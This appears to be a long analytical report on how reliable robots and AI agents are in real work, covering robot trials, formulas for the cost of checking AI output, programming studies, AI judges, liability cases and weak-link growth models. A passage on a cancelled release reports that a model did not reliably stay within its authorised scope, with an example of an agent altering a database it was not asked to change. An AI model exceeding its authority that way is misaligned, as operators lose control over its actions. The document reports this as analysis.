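RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) covers a laundry where Physical Intelligence worked with Weave Robotics. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* covers a Chinese bearing factory that uses humanoid robots from Leju Robotics. *Introducing PhAIL* presents an open benchmark that times a robot arm as it moves items.

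| Robot and task | Success | Speed against a person | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and stowing varied goods | over 99% in deployments of this type | close to equal | Working warehouse | Rivière and Denain |
| DYNA, folding towels | 99% accepted | about 60% (on napkins) | Paying customers | Rivière and Denain |
| Leju's Kuavo, loading parts | over 98% | about 40% | Working factory | City News Service |
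| Figure, handling parcels on a conveyor | 95% | about 25% | One-hour demonstration | Rivière and Denain |
| Physical Intelligence and Weave, laundry | ran unaided 92% of the time | not given | Customer trial | RoboHorizon |
| Figure, chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% | not given | Company test | Market Business News |
| π0.5, moving items between containers | 48.5% of items | 5% | Benchmark | *Introducing PhAIL* |

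The robots that do paid work well have simple jobs. Vulcan can handle anything from a book to a bag of sweets, but it stands in one place, in a zone without people, and calls for help when it can't manage an item. DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Towels are all roughly the same shape, so this is little evidence that the robots could fold a household's jumpers.

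A robot with a high success rate can still need a lot of human help. The bearing factory's humanoids handled over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, or about 60 an hour. If they fail on 2% of parts and each failure needs a person, somebody has to step in about every 50 minutes. In March 2026 results from the PhAIL benchmark, π0.5 needed someone to step in every four minutes. In the laundry, the robot needed help for nearly five minutes in every hour. A company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models still has a "remote intervention team", though it says in a comment published by Physical Intelligence that newer versions mean "less fatigue" for the team.

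Even if every robot ran for one thousand hours in a year, that is only about half of what a full-time employee works. In Figure's pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, the robots ran for about 1,250 hours over ten months. They placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, or about 72 an hour, and helped to build more than 30,000 cars. This was real production work, but BMW had to install extra barriers and improve the plant's wireless network to support it.

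Many of the other announcements concern trials that have barely begun:

- GXO, a logistics company, may put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in warehouses over four years if tests succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)).
- The farm equipment maker AGCO will start a pilot with Agility Robotics in 2027 but has disclosed neither the price nor the number of robots (Under30CEO's *Humanoid Robots Head to the Factory Floor at AGCO*). Agility claims more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation for its robot, Digit.
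- Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid in California, and Elon Musk said that customers might receive the first ones in 2027 (Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).
- LG has tried a wheeled robot at its washing machine plant in Tennessee, where it carried washer tops and loaded drain pumps.

Google's most relevant published results are older and come from the laboratory. Its Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged cables into the front of a computer, and another Google robot took about four times as long as a person to lace shoes. Neither result shows that a robot could work inside a cramped computer case or on an unfamiliar boot.

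Investors are paying for what these companies might do later. Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) reports that the company was in talks in October at a valuation of about $20 billion, with no revenue yet. That month the company opened its models to outside developers. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows partners using them to load trucks with gravel and finish metal parts, and mentions network problems at some sites, but gives no success rates. It advises developers to train on demonstrations, test the robot, and collect more data wherever it fails, which means fixing a long tail of failures one kind at a time.

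Home robots are even further behind. 1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000 or $499 a month, but it will arrive with only basic abilities, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise anything complicated. The robot therefore relies on a person for some of its thinking, much as the office shop relied on people for physical work. LG doesn't expect to sell home humanoids until about 2030.

### Hands, batteries, safety and price

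Better software would not close the whole gap in speed between robots and people. On the PhAIL benchmark, a person working by hand moved 1,331 items an hour, a person steering the robot by remote control moved 330, and the best AI model moved 64. The robot and its controls therefore caused about a fourfold loss, which would remain even if the model matched the human operator. The model caused a further fivefold loss.

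Good robot hands are expensive. At a robotics conference in November, ChinaTalk found the company Sharpa selling its best ones for $50,000 each, nearly four times the $13,500 that Rivière and Denain give for a complete Unitree G1 humanoid. A factory robot that repeats one task can often use a simple gripper or suction cup instead, but a home robot needs a more versatile hand because cutlery, bedding and jars each require a different grip.

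Battery life and strength also limit how much work a robot can do in a day. eWeek's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot* describes AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon that Volvo is training in Belgium. Volvo says the robot can carry 10 kilograms, but Hexagon rates it for 8 kilograms when carrying continuously. It runs for five hours on a charge and can change its own battery in a minute. Battery life is therefore manageable in a factory, where somebody can install a charging station, but a bigger problem on a building site.

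Safety is a harder problem. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed robot arm safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much and its weight falls twice as far, so its fall releases about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Factories can fence the robots off, but that removes much of the reason for buying a machine shaped to work among people. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on a separate safety standard for robots that have to balance. LG said in November that it would seek pilot certification in South Korea for its robot, which avoids the balance problem by moving on wheels.

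A robot's purchase price may matter less than how many hours it can run dependably. Makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, for a total of $740 million, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by City News Service. That is about $30,000 each. Spread over three years, that price comes to $10 an hour if the robot runs 1,000 hours a year, and $2 an hour if it runs 5,000, which is close to the 20-hour days that Agility is aiming for. If the robot works at 40% of human speed, like the ones in the bearing factory, the work a person does in an hour costs $25 or $5. These figures leave out installation, maintenance and the wages of whoever frees the robot when it gets stuck.

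Humanoids also compete with ordinary machines. A fixed arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, compared with 35 to 40 for the humanoid and about 15 for a skilled worker. The bearing factory chose humanoids because small firms often change what they make, and a fixed arm must be adapted each time. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025. Most follow a set program, and factories install more than 600,000 a year. City News Service expects Chinese shipments of humanoids to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026.

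Shipment figures overstate how much work humanoid robots do, because many of the robots go to laboratories. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese manufacturers' main customers are researchers at universities and AI companies. A US rule from July restricts imports of new humanoid models, which may make them harder for American buyers to get. One roboticist told ChinaTalk in 2025 that even if the general robot brain were solved overnight, that would be only about 20% of the way to having a real impact on the world.

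## Checking costs, liability and the price of an error

The reliability a job requires depends on how much a failure costs compared with what a success saves, and on how much it costs to catch the failure in time. An error rate of one in fifty may be good enough for a factory robot that sometimes drops a part, but an agent that sends payments to the wrong account at that rate may cost its owner more than it saves.

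### Work that nobody checks

Suppose a firm lets an agent work unattended. Each success is worth V, each failure costs L, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The average gain per task is pV − (1 − p)L, which is positive when:

p > L ÷ (V + L)

If an agent saves $4 of a clerk's time on each invoice and a wrong payment costs $200 to put right, a failure costs 50 times what a success saves, and the agent has to be right more than 98% of the time. If a failure costs no more than a success saves, 50% is enough. This helps to explain why people took up chatbots so quickly for brainstorming, where a bad suggestion takes only a few seconds to read. If a failure costs 99 times what a success saves, the agent has to be right 99% of the time, and at 999 times the figure is 99.9%, so each tenfold rise in the cost of failure adds about one nine to the required success rate.

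L is an average over all failures, and a single rare disaster can account for most of it. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong payments cost $10 each and the last costs $19,010. The average is $200, but a firm that had seen only a few dozen mistakes would probably think it was $10. It would then accept an agent that was right 72% of the time.

The formula also compares the agent with a clerk who never makes mistakes. If the clerk gets 1% of invoices wrong, with the same consequences, the agent needs to get only about 97% right.

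### Work that somebody checks

Now suppose a reviewer spends time c checking each output, catches every error, and redoes the failed tasks from scratch, which takes the usual human time h. The average time per task is c + (1 − p)h. This is less than h when:

p > c ÷ h

If checking takes a third of the time the job takes, an agent that succeeds 34% of the time is barely worth using, because it saves less than 1% of the working time. One that succeeds 90% of the time saves 57%. Even a perfect agent saves only two-thirds, because the reviewer still has to check everything.

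OpenAI's GDPval is a benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations. By their own estimates, experts spent an average of 404 minutes per task on 220 of these tasks, while graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's output (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The break-even success rate is therefore about 27%, or 28% for GPT-5 if we include the time it takes to produce a draft. The table shows how many times faster each model would make the work.

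| Model | Output better than the expert's | Speed-up with no review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is below the break-even rate, so using it slows the expert down. Trying again slows the expert further because every new attempt needs another review. GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as an expert if nobody reads its work, but only 1.12 times as fast if somebody reads it once and redoes the failures.

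That estimate is probably too low. It counts an output as a success only if graders preferred it to the expert's, and assumes the expert starts again on all the rest. When other experts looked at GPT-5's outputs on the tasks it had lost, they rated only about 29% of those outputs as bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only that 29%, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.2. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, calculates an upper limit of 3.56 if no output needed repair. Newer models can't exceed that limit by much unless reviewing becomes faster. It may well do so, since the graders were comparing several pieces of work they hadn't commissioned.

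Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of all its outputs. Even if no other failures mattered, using the model unattended would lose money if each catastrophic mistake cost more than about nine weeks of an expert's time.

### Reviewers who miss errors

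Real reviewers overlook things. Let m be the share of errors that the reviewer misses, and let L be the loss from each error that gets through. The agent now pays when:

p > (c + mL) ÷ (h + mL)

If m is zero, this becomes c ÷ h. If nobody checks, c is zero and m is 1, which gives the first formula again, with the human time saved as V. The table shows the success rate an agent needs when checking takes a third of the human time.

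| Errors the reviewer misses | L is 5 times h | L is 50 times h | L is 500 times h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1% | 37% | 56% | 89% |
| 10% | 56% | 89% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 81% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| No checking at all | 83% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The 34% figure depends heavily on the reviewer catching every error. When an error costs 50 times as much as the job, a reviewer who misses one error in ten raises the requirement to 89%, and one who misses half is barely better than no reviewer.

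A firm should stop checking an agent's work once the agent's error rate falls below c ÷ ((1 − m)L), because checking then costs more than the errors it catches. In the case where L is 50 times h and the reviewer misses 10% of errors, this threshold is 0.74%. The firm should therefore keep the work with its staff if the agent errs more than 11% of the time, use the agent with a reviewer between 11% and 0.74%, and drop the reviewer below that. By the rule of three, it would need about 400 checked tasks in a row without an error to be confident that the rate is below 0.74%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar abrupt switches in a more general model, where a small change in a worker's or an AI's ability can move the worker from doing a task alone to delegating it.

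Reviewers can also choose how long to check. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error rises with checking time, but ever more slowly. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, or ten hours if it reaches the client. A reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate should check until the chance that an error remains falls below about 0.85%. While the AI's error rate is above that level, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer checks less. A tenfold fall in the AI's error rate saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, whether it goes from 10% to 1% or, if the stakes are high enough, from 1% to 0.1%.

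A reviewer who trusts the AI too much will appear more productive. If the AI errs ten times as often as the reviewer believes, and on more than 8.5% of tasks, the reviewer saves 12 minutes per task but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. These numbers depend on the assumed relation between checking time and error detection, but Lijo proves that too much trust never makes the work both faster and better, whatever that relation is.

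In a well-known experiment, management consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting took 26.2 minutes, against 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, against 84.5% of the others. Lijo calculates that GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

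### What happened when programmers used AI

The best evidence on checking comes from programming, because programmers already review each other's work. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, a colleague reads it, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the shared code.

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought it had made them faster. Lijo's reanalysis found that total hours were 24% higher with AI, and that the interval for the 19% figure just included zero under a method better suited to small groups. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. The trial doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from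 checking. Developers spent 14.9 minutes fixing each change after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, but this difference could easily be chance.

The slowdown is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people who valued AI most tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

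People give much higher figures when asked directly. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Code can pass automated tests and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. In a March study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three well-known projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written each one. Almost all the changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. Some of the rejected code was untidy, some broke other parts of the program, and some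 didn't fix the problem.

The formulas should therefore use the success rate as judged by maintainers rather than by the benchmark. But the models in the study had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the change and resubmit it. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

Reviewers can also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. More people were also submitting them, so the total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each with about twice as much to read.

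The company coped mostly by having people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that programmers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that the company could skip some human review without immediate harm. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. They also attribute only part of the doubling to AI. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase per developer, at a company with unusually generous AI budgets.

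Studies disagree about how much extra attention AI-written code needs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review. He et al. found no extra rounds, but about 20% more time between the first human review and the merge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, by about eight percentage points. Adjusting each contributor's influence on the average removed the gap, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

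More code also leads to a much smaller percentage increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers, before and after they adopted AI tools, with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

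Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing and launching. But their data don't measure how long reviews took, and part of the difference may be due to developers putting more changes into each release. They also found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in total use, and better checking wouldn't necessarily increase it.

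### Why AI judges don't yet remove the cost

If a second AI could check the first one's work, the checking cost c would fall to the price of the computing. The Center for AI Safety tried this with an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index. It set the judge's pass mark so that the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, about the same share as people had accepted. With that pass mark, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

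The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, but only 15 were good enough. Even if the 43 included all 15, a firm that relied on the judge would have sent clients 28 pieces of unacceptable work. The judge would still have caught 88% of the failures in that case, but failures were so common that the 12% it missed outnumbered the successes. The same judge would be far more useful for an agent that usually succeeds.

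An imperfect judge can still save time as a first filter. If it had rejected none of the good projects, a person would have had to inspect 43 projects instead of 240 to find the 15 good ones. It also ranked the models in nearly the right order. But its pass mark worked only for the older models, perhaps because newer models' failures look more convincing, so someone has to check the pass mark against human judgments again whenever the model changes.

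Judges do better when they can easily look up the right answer and do so. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could check against company filings. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model let no wrong figure through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained an error after review. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the error, it made the correction.

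This small experiment used one model and errors that Lijo had planted. It suggests that a firm could prevent such lapses by requiring the judge to check every line, but that costs money. In another of Lijo's tests, a cheap model's drafts plus a full review cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and neither method produced any errors. In work such as design or strategy, the judge often has no filing to check against, and a judge built on a similar model may miss the same errors as the writer.

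### Who pays for a mistake

Courts and contracts determine how much of L falls on the firm that uses an AI system. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told Moffatt that passengers could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The correct policy was on another page of the website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another.

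The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum is tiny, but it can still be large compared with what a chatbot saves per answer. If each answer saved C$6 of an employee's time and every wrong answer cost C$650.88, the chatbot would have to be right 99.1% of the time to break even. Most wrong answers cost far less because customers notice them, ignore them or never complain.

Later cases have mostly left responsibility with the people who used the AI. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing a brief with quotations that ChatGPT had invented. Soon afterwards, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained made-up references. Sellers of software may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue Workday,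 which makes screening software, as an agent of the employers that used the software. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

A contract that shifts part of the loss to the seller lowers the reliability a buyer needs. If L is 50 times V and the seller agrees to cover half, the buyer's threshold falls from 98% to about 96%. But the contract doesn't reduce the total loss, and a seller that expects many claims will charge more.

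Insurance spreads the cost in a similar way, but some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI. In 2025 WR Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These don't automatically affect professional indemnity policies, which cover many of the mistakes an office agent might make. Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one model's mistake can affect thousands of customers at once. But in 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

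### A cancelled release, and surveys of trust

An AI developer has to consider losses across all its customers. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The Princeton researchers' definition of reliability includes keeping to an operator's rules, so this was a reliability failure, and it stopped the release of a model from a line that leads many benchmarks.

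Checking the finished work gives little protection against this kind of failure. An agent asked to repair one database might repair it perfectly but also change a second one. A reviewer would have to inspect everything the agent did, which raises c, or the firm would have to restrict the agent's access, which limits the work it can do. For a developer, even a low failure rate can mean many incidents. If customers give a model ten million tasks a day and it exceeds its authority in one in 100,000, that makes 100 incidents a day. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so the decision delayed the product line by only weeks.

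Firms may also be growing more cautious, but the evidence is weak. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked its readers whether they let AI agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or were working towards it within a year. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share saying yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

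A 19-point fall in a month is more than one would expect from changes in company policy. The two surveys reached different, self-selected groups, and the August one had only 140 respondents, more of them senior buyers than in July. The share also fell among senior buyers, from 88% to 61%, so their greater number doesn't explain the whole fall. The question also combines current practice with plans. In August only 32% of the organisations with autonomous agents already allowed such changes without human review, and only for certain low-risk agents or changes. Of the respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% recalled at least one system in the past year that passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer.

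## How unautomated steps limit the whole economy

AI agents can write code faster than people can review it, so the reviewers limit how much finished software a firm gets. Similarly, when machines take over most but not all tasks in an economy, the remaining tasks can limit total output. Economists have modelled this using both the quality of each step in a job and the amount of each task that people and machines can do.

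### When one bad step spoils the result

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal, known as an O-ring, had failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal in 1993. In his O-ring model, the qualities of the steps multiply:

value of the output = value of perfect output × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one step, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). If a job has ten steps and a worker does each at a quality of 0.9, the result is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of a perfect one. If an AI system does nine steps perfectly but the tenth at 0.5, its average quality is 0.95, but the result is worth only half as much as a perfect one. If the system can't do the tenth step and nobody else does it, the result is worthless.

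Improving a step is worth more when the other steps are good. Raising the tenth step from 0.9 to 1 adds about four percentage points if the other nine are at 0.9, but ten points if they are perfect. In a 2015 passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, the economist David Autor made the general point that when automation makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps left to people become more valuable.

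The model suits jobs where a partly correct result is useless. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who follows only most of a recipe. The model is less suited to work such as writing a market report. A report with one weak chapter still has some value, so multiplying the chapters' qualities would exaggerate the damage.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, January 2026) applies the model to AI. It adds a worker with a fixed amount of time, who can spend more of it on the remaining steps when a machine takes over the others. Suppose the worker in the example spends an hour on each of the ten steps, and could raise a step's quality from 0.9 to 0.95 by spending two hours on it. If a machine takes over five steps at a quality of 0.9, the worker can spend two hours on each of the other five, and the value rises from 35% to 46%, even though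 the machine does its steps no better than the worker did. A machine with a quality of 0.86 would still be slightly better than no machine.

A firm therefore can't decide which steps to automate by comparing the worker and the machine on each step separately. Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may do best to automate several steps at once or none of them, and that labour income can rise while only some steps are automated. In the example, an extra point of quality on one of the worker's own steps is worth 24% more than before.

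But the employer may keep that gain if many people can do the remaining steps, because competition between them will hold wages down. Gans warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an article for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, that wages and employment can move in opposite directions, because automation that makes expertise less scarce may lower pay while creating more jobs. The worker also loses the advantage if a machine can do the last step.

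### When some tasks become free

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) modelled an economy whose output depends on how much of each task people and machines do. Charles Jones has since developed the model with Christopher Tonetti. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarce ones are weak links that limit how much the others can add to output.

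If y is the amount of each task, and the tasks are equally important, then:

output = [average of y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose L workers spread themselves evenly over the tasks, so that y equals L for each one and output is also L. Then AI makes a share s of the tasks free and unlimited. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and an unlimited y raised to a negative power is zero. The automated tasks therefore add nothing to the average. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those has L/(1−s) workers, which gives:

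output = [(1−s) × (L/(1−s))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

= (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)) × L/(1−s)

= L × (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

If the workers can't move, each remaining task still has L workers, and output rises by the smaller factor (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). The table shows how many times larger output becomes in each case.

| σ | Half of tasks free, workers move | Half free, workers can't move | 90% free, workers move | 90% free, workers can't move |
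|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 367 | 37 |

Weak links do not always make the gains from automation small, but most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers can move to the tasks that remain, automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies output by 100. Automating nine-tenths of the remaining tasks multiplies it by 100 again.

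The larger figures are also possible only if nine-tenths of all workers move into a tenth of the tasks and do them as well as the people already there. An accountant can't become an electrician in a week, so the smaller figures are probably more accurate for the first years.

Making AI faster at the tasks it can already do adds little to output after a certain point. If half of all tasks become ten times as productive, and σ is 0 (meaning one task cannot substitute for another), output rises by a factor of 1.8. Unlimited productivity in those tasks would raise it by a factor of only 2.

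A factory trial shows this on a small scale. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that took over soldering motor cables. It nearly doubled the speed of one production stage, cutting the time from 319 seconds to between 160 and 176. But making a whole motor took 3,197 seconds, so the estimated gain in total output was only about 5%. Even if the stage took no time at all, the gain would be 11%. Both estimates are based on the sum of the stage times, as if the factory made one motor at a time. If it works on several at once, output depends on the slowest stage, and speeding up any other might add nothing.

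*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes the formula for workers who can't move and applies it to the US economy, with s as a share of GDP. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3.

They also assume that work people could do at a computer accounts for a third of GDP. This is plausible because jobs that can be done from home earn 46% of US wages, and wages make up about two-thirds of GDP. Automating all of this work without limit would raise GDP by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, and by half if σ is 0.5. If the displaced workers moved to other jobs and were fully productive there, the gain could reach 80% with σ at 0.3.

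### Estimating σ and the share of tasks

No one can observe σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital such as machines. One review of these studies estimates about 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates include cases where firms switch whole tasks from people to machines, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit for σ and use 0.3.

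Computers' share of the income earned by US businesses fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other things, firms should have bought enough additional computing to raise that share. This is good evidence that the elasticity of substitution (σ) was below 1 for older computers, but AI may be able to replace a wider range of work.

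Other economists use higher values. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth generally put σ between 0.5 and 0.67. GATE, a model by Epoch AI, uses 0.61, with an upper limit of 0.83. At 0.83, making 90% of tasks free would multiply output by about 760,000 if workers could move to the remaining tasks, so the formula is of little use for forecasting unless economists can narrow the range of σ. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that σ may also change over time.

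The share of tasks that AI can automate is equally uncertain. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* cites an estimate that 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have over half affected. But AI may affect a task without being able to take it over. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) says an occupation can survive even when AI can do many of its tasks, for example because lower prices increase demand.

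Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate the share of tasks that machines had taken over, which came to 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. From this they calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. But if automation went only half as fast as these estimates imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. In the January draft, they called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results.

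### How far growth forecasts differ

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. After ten years, output would be less than 1% higher on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher on theirs. Estimates tend to be low when they assume that AI will take over few tasks in that time. For example, cutting the cost of tasks worth 5% of GDP by 15% saves only 0.75% of GDP.

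Jones and Tonetti look further ahead and also let AI automate research, so that automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they estimate for US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. The January draft put that gain at 19%, so the result is sensitive to fairly small revisions.

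If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both scenarios use a σ of 0.3, so the speed of automation, and whether every task is eventually automated, can matter as much as σ. The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, which is evidence against it so far.

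In the slower scenario, growth looks the same for about 75 years with or without permanent weak links, the tasks that always need people. If these make up 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

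Epoch AI is more optimistic. Jones and Tonetti list its work among studies in which growth could become explosive once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% and argues that Jones underestimates how general AI will be and how soon automation will come.

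### Ways around a weak link

Bayesian Investor also objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, when firms can change how they work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain. Suppose AI does four steps of a five-step process well, but a clerk is slightly better at the third. If the firm chose the better worker for each step, it would give the third step to the clerk. A person would then have to check the AI's work after step two, do step three and hand the work back to the AI. If the AI does all five steps, the firm needs only one check at the end. A small improvement in the AI at one step can therefore save a lot of work by joining two chains.

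A new product can avoid a weak link. Video rental shops needed people to restock shelves and serve customers, and streaming removed both tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat such changes as better ways of doing an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using satellite-guided tractors. They also tried a version of the model with new kinds of goods, and say that many of its predictions were the same. Their reply is reasonable for tilling, but less convincing when a new product removes a task that everybody thought essential.

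Cheap cognitive work can also replace some physical work. If a third of a repair firm's visits are return visits made because the technician brought the wrong part, perfect diagnosis would let the same technicians do 50% more repairs. But each repair would still need one visit. So σ may be high at first and fall as firms eliminate the avoidable physical work, which is one reason to doubt any single value for it.

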